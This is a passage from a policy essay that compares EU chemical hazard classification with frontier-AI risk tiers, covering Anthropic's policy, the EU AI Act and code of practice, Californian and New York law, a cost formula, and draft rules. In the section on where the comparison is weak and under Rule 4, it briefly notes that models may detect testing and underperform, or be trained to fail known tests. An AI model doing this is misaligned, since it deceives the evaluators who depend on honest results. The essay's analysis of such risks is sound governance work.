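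Version 3.4 has stricter rules for a full external review. Reviewers can't have a financial interest in Anthropic, and the Long-Term Benefit Trust must approve them. They receive a nearly unredacted report within a week of the board receiving it, and Anthropic asks them to publish their comments within 30 days. They must say where they disagree and whether the redactions in the public report hide anything important to the disagreement. They can publish what they like as long as they protect confidential information.

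Anthropic has to arrange this review only if a risk report is significantly redacted and covers a "highly capable" model, meaning one that crosses the automated research threshold. The November determination relied on future models, so it is unclear whether that determination makes any current model "highly capable". In its plan for the threshold, Anthropic separately promises at least one external review of its risk reports, so the definition may matter less.

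The Trust can also request a review. In *Anthropic Risk Report*, Mowshowitz (thezvi) noted that the Trust had not requested one for the August report and recommended that it do so next time.

Nobody in this process can overrule the chief executive on behalf of the public. In a 2024 discussion of *Anthropic's updated Responsible Scaling Policy*, one participant objected that a chief executive has a huge incentive to release models. Another replied that the chief executive and the Responsible Scaling Officer would only approve or reject a report arguing that a model was below the threshold. Needing a written argument limits their discretion, but under the 2024 policy, as quoted in *Anthropic rewrote its RSP*, they also proposed changes to the threshold.

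In *We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2*, Anthropic's chief executive proposed legislation with stronger requirements for risk assessment, testing and auditing (Amodei, 2026). Evaluators would work inside companies and have access similar to that of employees. Anthropic has begun to work with such evaluators voluntarily.

### The EU's procedure for systemic risk

The EU's AI Act lets a public authority classify an AI model against its developer's wishes. The Act has only two tiers for general-purpose models, those with systemic risk and those without. A provider of a model with systemic risk must assess and reduce those risks, report serious incidents and protect the model against theft. The classification does not determine whether the model has reached one of the developer's own thresholds, such as CB-2.

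Under Article 51 of the Act, a model has systemic risk if it has "high-impact capabilities", defined as capabilities that match or exceed those recorded in the most advanced models. The Act presumes that a model has them if its training took more than 10^25 computing operations. A common rule of thumb is that training takes six operations per weight per token of training text. A model with 100 billion weights trained on 20 trillion tokens would therefore need about 1.2 × 10^25 operations, just above the threshold.

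Article 52 then sets out the procedure, according to the text in the European Commission's *Article 52*:

1. The provider notifies the Commission within two weeks of meeting the condition or of learning that it will meet it. A company planning a very large training run may therefore have to give notice before the model exists.
2. With the notification, the provider can argue that its model is an exception and does not present systemic risks because of its specific characteristics.
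3. If the provider's arguments are not well enough supported, the Commission rejects them and the model counts as having systemic risk.
4. The Commission can also designate a model on its own initiative or after an alert from a panel of independent scientists. It uses criteria in an annex to the Act, such as the model's size, its benchmark results and its number of users.
5. The provider of a designated model can ask for a reassessment after six months. It must give objective, detailed and new reasons that have arisen since the decision. If the Commission keeps the designation, the provider must wait another six months.

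Computing power is a crude sign of danger, but a company can estimate it before testing begins. In the rebuttal, the provider then bears the burden of proof, much as Anthropic did under its 2025 rule. A provider that has not tested its model properly will struggle to show that the model is an exception.

The reassessment rule applies to models the Commission has designated. Its wording does not cover a model that the law presumes to be risky and whose provider failed to rebut the presumption. The Commission "may" reassess, so even a good request does not guarantee a new decision. The request must also give new reasons, so a provider that thinks the Commission misread the original evidence would have to go to court, as the users of titanium dioxide did.

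Six months is short for chemical regulation but long for an AI model. Anthropic released Mythos 5, 5.1 and 5.2 within about five months. High-impact capabilities are also defined relative to the most advanced models, so an old model could stop meeting the definition because newer models are better. That could be a new reason for a reassessment, even though the model would be as dangerous as before.

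The Commission must publish a list of models with systemic risk, but Article 52 does not require it to publish providers' arguments or its reasons for rejecting them. Outsiders therefore cannot easily tell whether any provider has used the rebuttal, or how strong the evidence would need to be.

### Tiers and margins in the EU's code of practice

A provider can show that it meets its duties under the AI Act by following the EU's code of practice for general-purpose AI, which the Commission published in July 2025. Anthropic, OpenAI and Google have signed it. The code's safety and security chapter requires each company to define measurable risk tiers for every systemic risk it identifies. The tiers must be based at least partly on capabilities and include at least one that the model has not yet reached. The company must also explain how it will decide whether the risk at each tier is acceptable.

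That decision must include a safety margin for three kinds of uncertainty. The model may become more capable after the assessment, for example when users build better tools around it. The tests may have missed some of its ability because elicitation was weak. And the safeguards may fail or people may find ways around them.

Suppose, with invented numbers, that a company thinks a model becomes dangerous at a score of 70 on a certain test. If weak elicitation could lower the score by 10 points and new tools could add 5, the company might apply the higher tier's protections from a score of 55. The code does not set the margin, so another company could start at 65 on the same test. But the code requires each company to justify its choice to the EU's AI Office, which a purely voluntary policy would not.

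Companies that follow the code should also use independent evaluators, with some exceptions, such as when a model is similar to one the company has already shown to be safe. These evaluators provide evidence but do not choose the tier. The Commission can demand documents, test a model itself, and require a provider to restrict or withdraw it. Companies that build products on a model can file a formal complaint with the AI Office if they think the model's provider has broken the rules. This is their most direct way to challenge a provider's risk assessment, though the Act does not give them a right to a different tier.

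### California and New York

California's SB 53, in force since January 2026, lets companies choose their own risk thresholds. Its main duties apply to developers that have more than $500 million in annual revenue and have trained a model with more than 10^26 operations. These developers must publish a framework that explains, among other things, how they define and assess thresholds for catastrophic risk. The thresholds may have several tiers. The law counts a risk as catastrophic if a single incident could kill or seriously injure more than 50 people or cause more than $1 billion in damage, which is far below the level of harm that OpenAI defines as severe.

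A developer can change its thresholds, but must publish any material change to its framework, along with a justification for it, within 30 days. It must follow its published framework and must not make materially false or misleading statements about catastrophic risk. The state's attorney general can seek up to $1 million for each violation.

These rules would work against a company that ignored its own threshold or lied about a test result, but they would be much harder to use against one that had honestly set a threshold too high. Anthropic also keeps a separate compliance framework for its legal duties, so changing its Responsible Scaling Policy does not necessarily change the document that California enforces.

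New York's RAISE Act takes effect in January 2027. The version legislators first passed would have banned releasing a model that created an unreasonable risk of critical harm, so the state could have disputed a company's judgement about a particular model. Later amendments removed the ban and brought the law close to California's. Large developers must publish their safety frameworks and report serious incidents within 72 hours, and a new state office will oversee them.

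Neither law lets a member of the public sue to have a model moved to a higher tier. An employee who believes a tier is dangerously low has somewhat more protection in California. Staff there who are responsible for assessing critical safety risks can report a specific and substantial danger to the authorities, and the developer can't punish them for it.

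## How should the cost of a tier set too high be weighed against one set too low?

When the evidence about a model or a chemical is incomplete, no rule can prevent both kinds of mistake. A more cautious rule leaves fewer dangers without protection but leads to more unnecessary protections. How cautious a developer or regulator should be depends on how bad each mistake would be, and a short calculation can compare the two.

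### A rule for choosing the tier

Let p be the probability that a model has a dangerous capability. If the developer chooses the higher tier and the model lacks the capability, the unneeded protections cost C. If it chooses the lower tier and the model has the capability, the missing protections lead to a loss of L. C and L are both measured relative to choosing the right tier.

On average, the higher tier costs (1 − p) × C and the lower tier costs p × L. The higher tier is therefore better when:

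p > C / (C + L)

Suppose C is 1 and L is 50, in any unit. The cut-off is then 1/51, or about 2%. If the developer thinks there is a 10% chance that the model has the capability, the expected loss is 0.9 for the higher tier and 5 for the lower tier. At 1%, the expected loss is 0.99 for the higher tier and 0.5 for the lower tier.

This assumes that the protections work perfectly. Suppose a dangerous model would do 51 units of harm without protections, and the protections impose a burden of 1 unit whether or not the model is dangerous. Perfect protections would then save a net 50 units if the model is dangerous, as before. But if they prevent only half the harm, the cut-off rises to 3.9%, and if they prevent only a tenth, it rises to about 20%. Weak protections are therefore harder to justify on limited evidence. When the possible harm is very large, though, a developer with weak protections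 should also consider not releasing the model, an option the formula leaves out.

A further test can reduce the combined cost of both mistakes. Suppose p is 10%, and a test would detect 95% of models with the capability and clear 80% of those without it. If the developer follows the result, missed dangers cost 0.25 on average and unneeded protections cost 0.18, for a total of 0.43. Assigning the higher tier without the test would cost 0.9, so the test is worth running if it costs less than the difference, 0.47.

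But if the test detected only 80% of dangerous models, a model it cleared would still have a 2.7% chance of being dangerous. That is above the cut-off, so the developer would choose the higher tier whatever the result, and the test would be a waste of money.

The developer also needs to keep the protections on while it waits for the test result. If the test takes half the time that the model is in use, it saves only about half as much as an immediate result would. A slow laboratory trial is therefore worth less for an AI model that will soon be replaced than for a solvent that will be on sale for decades.

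### What standard of proof does "cannot rule out" imply?

In practice, ruling out a dangerous capability has to mean showing that its probability is below some cut-off, and the cut-off depends on how bad it is to set a tier too high compared with setting it too low. If "cannot rule out" covered any probability above zero, almost every model would belong in the higher tier. That would make sense only if protections had no drawbacks or the possible loss were infinite.

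| Loss from missing protections, compared with the cost of unneeded ones | Choose the higher tier above |
|---|---|
| The same | 50% |
| 5 times as large | 17% |
| 50 times as large | 2% |
| 1,000 times as large | 0.1% |

A developer that assigns the higher tier only when a capability is more likely than not treats both mistakes as equally bad. That would be hard to defend for a biological weapon. Epoch AI found that the biology tests on Claude Opus 4 and similar models gave no strong evidence that the models could help amateurs make such weapons, but still considered Anthropic's use of ASL-3 "largely justified". Those two views are consistent if even a low probability of the capability is enough to justify the higher tier.

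A low cut-off also produces many false positives. If a developer applied the higher tier to 100 models that each had a 3% chance of being dangerous, about 97 of them would not be dangerous. With a cut-off of 2%, all 100 decisions would still have been sensible. A long record of false positives therefore doesn't show that a developer has been too cautious.

Standards of proof from research can mislead people who assign risk tiers. Shrader-Frechette, in *Mischaracterizing Uncertainty in Environmental-Health Sciences*, argues that avoiding false positives seems appropriate in pure science, where nobody's welfare depends on the answer. A scientist loses little by waiting for better evidence before announcing an effect, but a regulator or developer that waits may leave people exposed to harm.

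Other industries publish numbers for the risk they will accept. *Risk thresholds for frontier AI* (Koessler, Schuett and Anderljung, 2024) gives two examples. In American aviation, a failure that would prevent safe flight and landing should have a probability of no more than 1 in a billion per flight-hour. In the British nuclear industry, a risk of death to a member of the public is unacceptable above 1 in 10,000 per plant-year and broadly acceptable below 1 in a million.

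Koessler and colleagues recommend that AI companies define similar limits and use them to help set capability thresholds. They advise against relying mainly on the limits for decisions, because estimates of AI risk are still very unreliable and a company would have an incentive to produce low ones. Estimates of p and L in the formula have the same problems. The formula is mainly useful for working out what a company must believe to justify its decision. For example, a company that put p at 10% and still chose the lower tier would have to believe that L was less than nine times C.

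The cut-off also depends on whose costs and harms are counted. A company pays for most of the protections, while the public would suffer most of the harm. If the company counted all of C but only a tenth of L, its cut-off in the example would be 17% instead of 2%. This is a good reason for governments to have a say in the level of acceptable risk, and Koessler and colleagues consider regulators the most legitimate bodies to set it.

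### How often are chemicals in the wrong tier?

Critics of precaution often claim that it leads to many false alarms. Hansen and Tickner tested this claim in *The precautionary principle and false alarms*, written for a 2013 report by the European Environment Agency. They searched the literature for terms such as "over-regulation" and "health scares", interviewed experts, and collected 88 cases that someone had called a false alarm. Most of the cases came from a few books and reports by critics.

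They counted a case as a false positive only if regulators had acted on the suspected risk and later evidence gave "high confidence", meaning at least 67%, that the risk did not exist. Their published list divides up as follows:

| Finding | Cases | Example |
|---|---|---|
| The evidence was still unsettled | 32 | Mobile phones |
| The risk was real | 28 | Acid rain |
| Regulators had not acted | 11 | The MMR vaccine and autism |
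| Critics had considered only part of the risk | 7 | Nuclear power |
| Reducing one risk could increase another | 6 | Nitrites in cured meat |
| Confirmed false positive | 4 | Saccharin |

The list contained few confirmed false positives, even though it was drawn largely from critics. But if all 32 unsettled cases turned out to be false positives, the share would rise from 5% to 41%. It is also very hard to confirm that a risk doesn't exist. Hansen and Tickner note that IARC had listed only one substance as probably not carcinogenic to humans. A study that requires strong evidence of safety before counting a false positive will find few, even if there are many.

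Hansen, Krayer von Krauss and Tickner (2007) first published the analysis in *Categorizing Mistaken False Positives in Regulation of Human and Environmental Health*. In *Regulatory False Positives*, Cox (2007) objected that they had labelled many uncertain risks as "real". Cox said they sometimes treated deliberately cautious regulatory assumptions as true values, and associations in studies of people as proof of cause. Hansen and Tickner later accepted that other researchers might sort the cases slightly differently, but stood by their main finding.

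Neither side can calculate an error rate from these cases, because nobody counted all the precautionary decisions they were drawn from. Only one of the four confirmed false positives, saccharin, involved classifying a chemical. The others concerned a flu vaccination campaign, a maize disease, and food irradiation.

There are well-known cases of the opposite mistake. The European Environment Agency's *Late lessons from early warnings* includes a chapter on lead in petrol, and the 14 cases in its first volume (2001) include asbestos, benzene and the industrial chemicals known as PCBs. Hansen and Tickner describe all 14 as early warnings that led to no preventive action. Legal Planet's *Everywhere and Forever All at Once* (2024) treats PFAS, a family of very persistent chemicals, as a more recent failure. The agency's editors asked industry for examples of unnecessary precaution for the 2001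 volume but received no suitable ones. Still, the collection was about late action, so it can show how harmful delay may be but not how often it happens.

ECHA's *2014 CMR Report* (2015) checked this more systematically by comparing suppliers' notifications in the EU's inventory of classifications with the binding harmonised classifications for substances that cause cancer, cause mutations or harm reproduction. Of 122,750 notifications for carcinogens, 5.9% used a milder classification than the law required. Many of these were filing errors. For one nickel compound, 1,005 of 1,136 notifications lacked the correct classification, but all of them included the right hazard statements. After ECHA corrected for such errors, the figure was 3.4% for carcinogens and between 3% and 4% for each of the other two hazards.

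These low rates measure how often suppliers failed to follow a decision that someone else had already made, so they are weak evidence of how well suppliers judge a chemical on their own. ECHA also didn't analyse notifications stricter than the law required, so the study can't show whether suppliers err more often towards caution or leniency.

Where suppliers do judge for themselves, they often disagree. According to National Law Review, the inventory held seven million classifications for about 350,000 substances by May 2025, an average of 20 per substance. DGUV's *Classification and Labelling Inventory (C&L)*, a page by Germany's statutory accident insurers, warns that most substances have many classifications and that ECHA does not check them. Some of these differences are legitimate, and where they aren't, the disagreement doesn't show which supplier is wrong.

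Missing data probably explain part of this. The European Commission (2021) reported that only about a third of REACH registration files fully met the rules.

### What do unneeded protections cost?

The main cost of classifying a chemical unnecessarily comes from other laws that rely on the classification. *Fulfilling the criteria for CLP classification* found that classifying a substance as a cause of cancer, mutations or reproductive harm triggered duties under 19 EU laws, seven of which banned some uses or exposures. A supplier can estimate the resulting lost sales fairly directly.

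AI developers have published only partial data on the equivalent effects of setting a model's tier too high or too low. The best figure for wrongly blocked requests comes from Anthropic, which said its safeguards on Fable 5 were triggered in fewer than 5% of sessions at launch. That could mean up to 50,000 sessions in every million, and the figure doesn't separate harmless requests from dangerous ones. If attackers ran ten of those million sessions and the safeguards stopped nine, nearly all the interrupted users would still be innocent. Whether the interruptions are justified depends on how much harm those nine sessions could have caused.

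Filters also need computing power. When Anthropic introduced its ASL-3 classifiers, it described the extra computation as "moderate", which is too vague to use in the formula. Once a developer has paid to build its first filters, C is lower for the next model. This lowers the cut-off, so another precautionary designation is easier to justify.

Delays can be expensive because a model may have only a few months before a better one replaces it. OpenAI held back a large training run for future versions of Astra while it set stricter security requirements. It restarted that run on August 28 but was still holding back some smaller runs on September 1. OpenAI gave no estimate of the cost. Some of the delay resulted from the Hugging Face incident, so not all of it should be attributed to Astra's tier.

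False alarms harm some users more than others. OpenAI warned that Astra's safety checks could stop legitimate work, including long tasks with no obvious connection to cybersecurity. People using ChatGPT or its coding tool Codex may be able to review a paused action and continue, but a task run through OpenAI's programming interface stops. A company that has built an automated service on the model would therefore suffer more from a false alarm than a person using ChatGPT or Codex.

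Exemptions for trusted users reduce these burdens unevenly. Under ASL-3, Anthropic offered them to organisations it already had a relationship with, if they could show that they were legitimate, had basic security and had a history of following its rules. A large vaccine laboratory can probably meet these conditions, but a new research group that has never been a customer would find it harder, even if its work were just as valuable.

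### Why is the benefit harder to measure?

Companies can count the blocked users who complain. But when no catastrophe happens, nobody can tell whether the protections prevented one. Suppose the protections cut the chance of an AI-assisted catastrophe from 1% a year to 0.5%. The chance of getting through ten years without one rises only from about 90% to 95%, so ten quiet years would be poor evidence that the protections had worked.

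Chemical regulators have the same problem, even though illness from chemicals is far more common. When the EU revised CLP, an internal review board asked the European Commission to explain why it could not quantify the expected benefits to health and the environment. In response, the Commission's *Impact Assessment Report* (2022) added calculations of the possible scale of the benefits, but its estimate of how labels would change consumer behaviour was still a guess.

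This imbalance can push decisions towards weaker protections, because a manager who sees a precise figure for lost customers and a vague one for prevented harm may give the precise figure too much weight. But a benefit that is hard to measure isn't necessarily large, and a developer could justify almost any restriction by assuming a big enough L. Developers can at least measure intermediate results, such as how many jailbreaks a filter stops, which indicate how much of the harm the protections might prevent.

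### The risks of caution

Hansen and Tickner list the legal scholar Cass Sunstein among the critics who think precaution sacrifices the benefits of whatever it restricts. Sunstein argues that a strict ban on uncertain risks would also forbid many precautions, because precautions can be dangerous too.

The American swine flu campaign of 1976 is a good example. A new strain of flu infected soldiers at a base in New Jersey and killed one of them. It resembled the strain behind the 1918 pandemic, and President Ford decided to vaccinate the whole country at a cost of $135 million. About 40 million people received the vaccine, but the epidemic never came. By mid-December, officials had reports of 107 cases of a rare nerve disease, including six deaths, and the disease was more common among vaccinated people.

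One adviser had suggested making the vaccine but storing it until there was a clearer sign of an epidemic. Others thought that distributing it would then take too long. AI developers have a similar option. They can build filters in advance and switch them on later, which should be much quicker than vaccinating a country. Waiting works less well for preventing theft, because better security doesn't recover weights that someone has already stolen.

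Sunstein's objection is a good reason to reject a rule based only on the model's danger, but not to reject the formula, provided that C includes all the harm that caution can do. If filters delayed medical research or stopped people from repairing software flaws, C might be 5 instead of 1, and the cut-off would rise from 2% to about 9%. That could change a close decision, but it would not justify ignoring a 20% chance of a dangerous capability.

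Regulators can also look for a measure that reduces both risks. In the 1970s, scientists found that nitrites in cured meat could form carcinogens in the body, but nitrites also prevent botulism, a rare and often fatal form of food poisoning. In 1978, US regulators required producers to use less nitrite and to add a compound that blocks the harmful reaction. Within a year after a monitoring programme began, nearly all bacon was free of confirmable levels of the carcinogens. A narrow filter with exemptions for vetted researchers also aims to reduce both risks.

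### Do repeated precautionary designations lose their meaning?

People may stop taking a warning seriously if most warnings turn out to be false. In June 2009, the World Health Organization moved a new flu strain to Phase 6, the top level of its pandemic scale. *The Pandemic That Wasn't*, an opinion piece in the Liberian newspaper The New Dawn, argued that false alarms made this designation "almost meaningless".

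Part of the trouble was that the scale measured how widely a virus had spread, not how ill it made people. The new strain had spread widely enough to reach the top level, which many people took to mean that it was unusually deadly. The historian Honigsbaum proposed reserving Phase 6 for strains that kill more than 1% of those infected. That would make the label more informative, but officials would have to wait for a reliable estimate of the death rate, which is hard to get early in an outbreak.

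Every new AI model could end up in the same high tier because nobody can rule out dangerous capabilities. Outsiders would then not be able to tell from the tier which models are most dangerous. Governments might also ignore a real finding of danger if ten earlier models had been given the same label as a precaution.

However, a tier also controls protections, which don't depend on public attention. A filter works equally well whether the model is the first or the tenth in its tier. The objection therefore applies much more strongly to using tiers as public warnings than to the protections. Developers could answer most of it by stating whether each designation is precautionary or a finding, with a rough probability. Readers would then know that most precautionary designations were likely to be false positives, and would have less reason to feel misled when one turned out to be.

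### Harmful substitution

Users may also respond to a higher tier by switching to something worse. Manufacturers that stop using a classified chemical need a replacement, and the replacement may have no warning only because nobody has tested it properly. This is a concern with phthalates, chemicals that make plastics flexible. *Identification and prioritisation for risk assessment of phthalates, structurally similar substances* covers possible replacements as well as phthalates, since a replacement may need its own risk assessment.

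Substitution can be beneficial too. Hansen and Tickner argue that cheap saccharin had discouraged companies from developing other low-calorie sweeteners, so action against it encouraged innovation even though the cancer warning was mistaken. They recommend comparing the alternatives before restricting a substance. For a chemical regulator, this means checking whether the likely replacement has good safety data or just has no hazard label.

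A user blocked by a heavily protected AI model can switch within minutes to a model that outsiders know much less about. In 2025, Epoch AI found no published information on whether four developers, xAI, Mistral, Alibaba and DeepSeek, had tested their models for biological risks. This doesn't show that their models were dangerous or had no safeguards.

If half of all attackers switched to an equally capable model without protections, the first company's protections would prevent at most half of the harm. In the earlier example, this would raise the cut-off from 2% to 3.9%, as it would if the filters failed half the time. If the unprotected model were much less capable, the protections would still prevent most of the harm, at least until the other developer caught up.

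By the same logic, OpenAI's rule lets it relax its safeguards if a rival releases a comparable model without them. Once attackers have an equally good alternative, one company's safeguards prevent less harm but burden its users just as much. But every company can reason this way. Each could correctly conclude that its own safeguards made little difference while the others had none, even if safeguards at all of them would prevent most of the harm.

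## Which chemical classification rules could be used for frontier models?

Legislators wrote chemical classification rules for products that stay the same for decades. AI models change much faster, so a rule that works for benzene may not work for an AI model.

### Where the comparison is weak

Benzene has the same properties in every drum, so laboratories that follow the same guideline should get similar results. A model's measured ability depends on how testers elicit it, and it can change after testing ends. The European Commission's *Safety & Security Chapter*, part of the EU's code of practice, requires a developer to update its assessment if further training, new tools or extra computing power materially change what a model can do. Unlike a chemical, a model may also detect that it is being tested and underperform.

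A chemical can harm people even if nobody intends it to, but a model's knowledge of weapons is dangerous mainly when someone sets out to use it. A tier based only on capability therefore leaves out important information about who can access the model and what they want. Sabotage by the model itself is an exception because it doesn't require a malicious user.

Models also spread differently from chemicals. *Frontier AI Regulation* (2023), an early proposal for rules on the most capable models, identified three problems: dangerous capabilities can appear unpredictably and go unnoticed, it is hard to stop a released model from causing harm, and models can proliferate rapidly. Chemical regulators are familiar with versions of the first two. The third is different because a thief who steals a model's weights can make as many copies as they like, which is impossible with stolen solvent.

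The largest practical difference is that developers can release new models much faster than the EU classifies chemicals. Between May 28 and September 1, 2026, Anthropic published system cards for Opus 4.8, Mythos 5, Sonnet 5, Opus 5 and Mythos 5.1. A harmonised classification in the EU has typically taken almost six years.

AI models are easier to regulate than chemicals in some ways. ECHA's inventory covers about 350,000 substances, whereas the independent experts who led drafting of the EU's safety chapter assumed it would apply to only 5 to 15 companies. Testers can also rerun a benchmark on an exact copy of a model within hours, while a cancer study of a chemical takes about two years and hundreds of animals.

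Developers can also change a model's safeguards after release, as Anthropic did with Fable 5's biology filters, whereas a chemical manufacturer can't relabel drums it has already sold. Anthropic also released one model with two sets of safeguards, as Fable 5.1 and Mythos 5.1. A developer that publishes a model's weights can no longer control the safeguards, so a mistake about the tier becomes permanent.

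### Proposals that borrow from other industries

The most direct comparison with chemicals is a blogger's thought experiment, *Can the regulation of hazardous substances help us think about regulation of AI?* (ldodds, 2020). It starts from "no data, no market", the principle behind REACH's registration duty. REACH also encourages companies that register the same substance to share data, partly to avoid repeating animal tests. Under a similar scheme, makers of AI for certain well-defined uses, such as facial recognition, would register their systems, test them by agreed methods and share data and costs. ldodds acknowledged that few AI applications may have similar enough data needs for this to work. The scheme probably suits frontier models better than most AI applications, since several developers test for the same dangerous abilities. *AI Model Registries* (2024), a later proposal for registering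 models, also cites ECHA's explanation of REACH.

*AI Behind Closed Doors* (2025) proposes limits on which of a company's staff may use a new model before its release, and for what. The limits are modelled on the test-marketing exemption in American chemical law, which a manufacturer can request from the EPA to try out a new chemical on a few customers. The manufacturer must show that the trial poses no unreasonable risk, and state the maximum quantity it will make and the maximum number of people who will receive the chemical or be exposed to it. This is a good rule to borrow because it doesn't require a precise measurement of the model's ability. If the developer has underestimated the model, limiting the number of users reduces the harm they could do.

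Other proposals draw on regulation outside chemicals. *Certified Safe* (2024) adapts the American procedure for certifying aircraft designs. A model would enter the process if its planned training run exceeded a high computing threshold, and oversight would begin during development, partly to prevent theft. The World Economic Forum's *What carbon markets can teach us about governing frontier AI* (2026) describes tradable permits for computing power. A developer would need more or fewer permits for the same training run depending on what independent evaluators found. *Boiler Wrecks, Tainted Meat, and Other Red Flags* (2026) draws on product-safety laws from the Industrial Revolution and recommends technical expertise and rules that can adapt.

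Ball and Ramakrishnan (2025), in *Entity-Based Regulation in Frontier AI Governance*, challenge the whole approach, arguing that laws should cover large AI developers rather than particular models or uses. This is persuasive for duties that don't apply to any one model, such as protecting company networks. But a developer still has to decide how strongly to protect each model, and tiers are useful for that whether the law regulates developers, models or uses.

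The seven rules below are drafts based on the chemical precedents. Developers or the EU already follow parts of most of them.

| Rule | Chemical precedent | Who already follows part of it |
|---|---|---|
| 1. Record why a model is below a threshold | CLP's three reasons for not classifying | EU code, in reports to regulators |
| 2. Label a tier known, presumed or suspected | Carcinogen Categories 1A, 1B and 2 | Google DeepMind's "cannot rule out" designation |
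| 3. Publish one statement weighing all the evidence | Committee opinions on harmonised classifications | System cards, Anthropic's risk reports, EU code |
| 4. Set a default tier and say what evidence lifts it | German water-hazard classes, limits on untested drug impurities | EU AI Act's computing threshold, Anthropic's 2025 rule |
| 5. Give provisional tiers a review date | Pesticide approvals that expire | EU code, Anthropic's risk reports |
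| 6. Set conditions for carrying over results | Read-across | EU code |
| 7. Let an independent body move models up or down | Harmonised classification | EU AI Act, for models with systemic risk |

### Rule 1: Record why a model is below a threshold

A developer that treats a model as below a threshold would give one of three reasons: tests show the model is below it, the tests are inconclusive, or nobody has run adequate tests. If the threshold covers several stages of a task, the developer would give a reason for each stage.

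Anthropic could have recorded Mythos 5's poor strategic judgement as a test result, but it would have had to record that the biological designs lacked an adequate test.

The EU code already requires developers to give the AI Office the relevant test results and explain some of the uncertainties. But they have to publish only a summary, and only where this is necessary to assess or reduce the risk. They don't have to publish one for a model they consider as safe as an earlier one.

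A company could still choose the most flattering reason. "Tests show it" has no fixed meaning when the tests are a few experts' ratings, so the developer should also have to state its estimated probability that the model has the ability, and the cut-off it used. The estimate would be a rough judgement, but outsiders could dispute it, and California's ban on materially false statements about catastrophic risk might deter a dishonest entry. The rule would take almost no work to follow, and developers could adopt it now.

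### Rule 2: Label a tier known, presumed or suspected

The label would sit beside the tier and grade the evidence that the model belongs there:

- **Known:** the model, or people using it, completed the dangerous task or a close and harmless equivalent.
- **Presumed:** controlled trials show a large uplift at most stages of the task, but nobody has tested the whole of it.
- **Suspected:** there is some positive evidence, such as a score above the experts' on a relevant benchmark, but it leaves out much of the task.

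An untested model would get none of these labels, because even "suspected" requires some evidence. The developer would mark its tier as a default instead.

Under the rule, Astra's Critical tier would have been labeled "known" from September 1, because its attacks on real software worked. ChatGPT agent would have been labeled "suspected" in biology. The rule would have been most useful for Mythos 5.1, because Anthropic would have had to choose one label for the model's CB-1 capabilities and use it throughout the system card.

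Experts may disagree about the labels even with written definitions, as they did over glyphosate, and AI developers have less guidance. The Frontier Model Forum, an industry body, points out in its issue brief *Frontier AI Biosafety Thresholds* that every member's biological threshold depends on a word such as "significant" or "meaningful", which leaves the developer to judge how much uplift is too much.

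This is a good reason not to attach protections to the label. If "suspected" meant weaker filters, developers would have an incentive to stop testing once they had just enough evidence for that label. The label is worth having purely as information, even if experts sometimes disagree about it, because readers can see from it how firm the decision is and what sort of evidence could overturn it.

### Rule 3: Publish one statement weighing all the evidence

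The statement would set out together the favourable and unfavourable evidence for each threshold, compare that evidence with the tiers above and below, and name a result that would have changed the decision. For biology, it could use the Frontier Model Forum's list of abilities to check: reasoning about new threats, acquiring materials, designing a weapon, releasing it, and carrying out research autonomously.

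The EU code already requires much of this. Before release, a developer must send the AI Office a report that justifies its decision and explains how testers elicited the model's abilities and how the model's scores compare with people's. The report must include at least five randomly chosen examples of the model's inputs and outputs from each relevant test. Random selection is valuable because a developer that picked the examples itself could make the model look more or less capable than it usually is.

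But a developer can write a thorough statement to justify a decision it has already made. Williams and Freund note that even Anthropic's new risk reports still rely largely on self-reporting. There is also no agreed formula for combining the evidence. The Frontier Model Forum recommends considering several evaluations together, but says it remains unclear which combination would show that a model has crossed a threshold.

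Developers should therefore write down which results would be decisive before they run the tests, and give that list to a regulator or outside reviewer. They could still argue afterwards that a surprising result was misleading, as Anthropic did for two of Opus 4.8's scores, but readers would know that the standard had changed. With this requirement added, the rule seems clearly worthwhile. Developers could give the regulator any details that would help someone make a weapon and leave them out of the public version.

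### Rule 4: Set a default tier and say what evidence lifts it

A new frontier model would start in the highest tier that any of the developer's earlier models had reached. If it was trained with much more computing power than those earlier models, it would start one tier higher. The developer would publish in advance what evidence would justify a lower tier.

Koessler and colleagues also recommend using computing power as a first filter. But a fixed threshold goes out of date. The chairs who drafted the EU's safety chapter warned that the AI Act's computing threshold might cover hundreds of models within a few years. Comparing each new model with the largest recent training runs would keep the filter limited to frontier models.

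Most developers test a model before they release it, so the default would mainly affect the period when only staff can use it. A developer could then apply the limits from *AI Behind Closed Doors*, letting a small, named group work with an untested model under strict security instead of stopping all work on it.

Naming the evidence in advance is much harder. Anthropic tried something similar and gave it up in 2024. According to its policy's changelog, Anthropic found that tests chosen beforehand might miss new risks or be stricter than necessary, and that its best tests changed too often for the board to approve each one. A developer might also train a model to do badly on a known test without making it less dangerous. Biology also has no agreed decisive test.

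Developers can avoid some of this by specifying how strong the evidence must be instead of naming a test. For example, they could require a trial precise enough to rule out a 50% increase in novices' success rate. They should also have to allow enough time for testing. Under the EU code, at least 20 business days is appropriate for most evaluations, so a developer that tested for only three days should normally have to keep the default tier.

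*No data, no market* (2023), by the environmental law group ClientEarth, argues that REACH failed to live up to that principle partly because its information requirements did not cover all substances. A default for AI models would fail in the same way if a capable model could stay below the computing filter, perhaps through more efficient training. A suspicious benchmark result should therefore trigger the default too. With these changes, the default is worth adopting, but in biology most developers will struggle to produce the evidence needed to lift it.

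### Rule 5: Give provisional tiers a review date

Chemical classifications don't normally expire, so a warning can stay in place for years after it is outdated, as saccharin's did. A rule for frontier models could set a review date for each precautionary designation. By that date, the developer would have to re-examine the evidence and report what it had done to find more.

The EU code requires an updated report at least every six months for a company's most capable models on the market. It makes exceptions, for instance when the model's abilities have not changed or the company will release a more capable model within a month. Anthropic plans to publish its risk reports every three to six months.

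Anthropic would probably have kept Claude Opus 4 in the same tier if it had reviewed the model six and twelve months after release, and the reviews would have added a little paperwork. The results of the novice laboratory trial were not yet public at six months, and at twelve months they were public but inconclusive.

Frequent deadlines can also make testing worse. Anthropic's first policy required evaluations every three months, and the company found that this pushed teams to run tests often instead of improving them. Anthropic once finished a round three days late and reported that the delay had produced better results. It then extended the interval to six months.

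Six months therefore seems a sensible starting point for the review interval, with a short form for a model that hasn't changed. An incident, a new tool or a much better test should bring the review forward. The tier should stay in force if the review finds nothing new. Otherwise a developer could escape a precautionary designation just by waiting.

### Rule 6: Set conditions for carrying over results

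The EU code already has detailed conditions for this. A developer can treat a new model as "similarly safe or safer" than a reference model, and skip some of the testing, if:

1. it foresees no materially different way for the new model to cause the harm in question;
2. the new model scores no higher, within a negligible margin of error, on quick benchmarks of both general ability and the specific dangerous ability; and
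3. it knows of no other difference that could materially increase the risk.

The reference model must normally have gone through a full assessment, which makes it harder to build a long chain of comparisons. But models on the market before the code was published in July 2025 can qualify without one. This exception matters less as those models become outdated, since few new frontier models will score below them.

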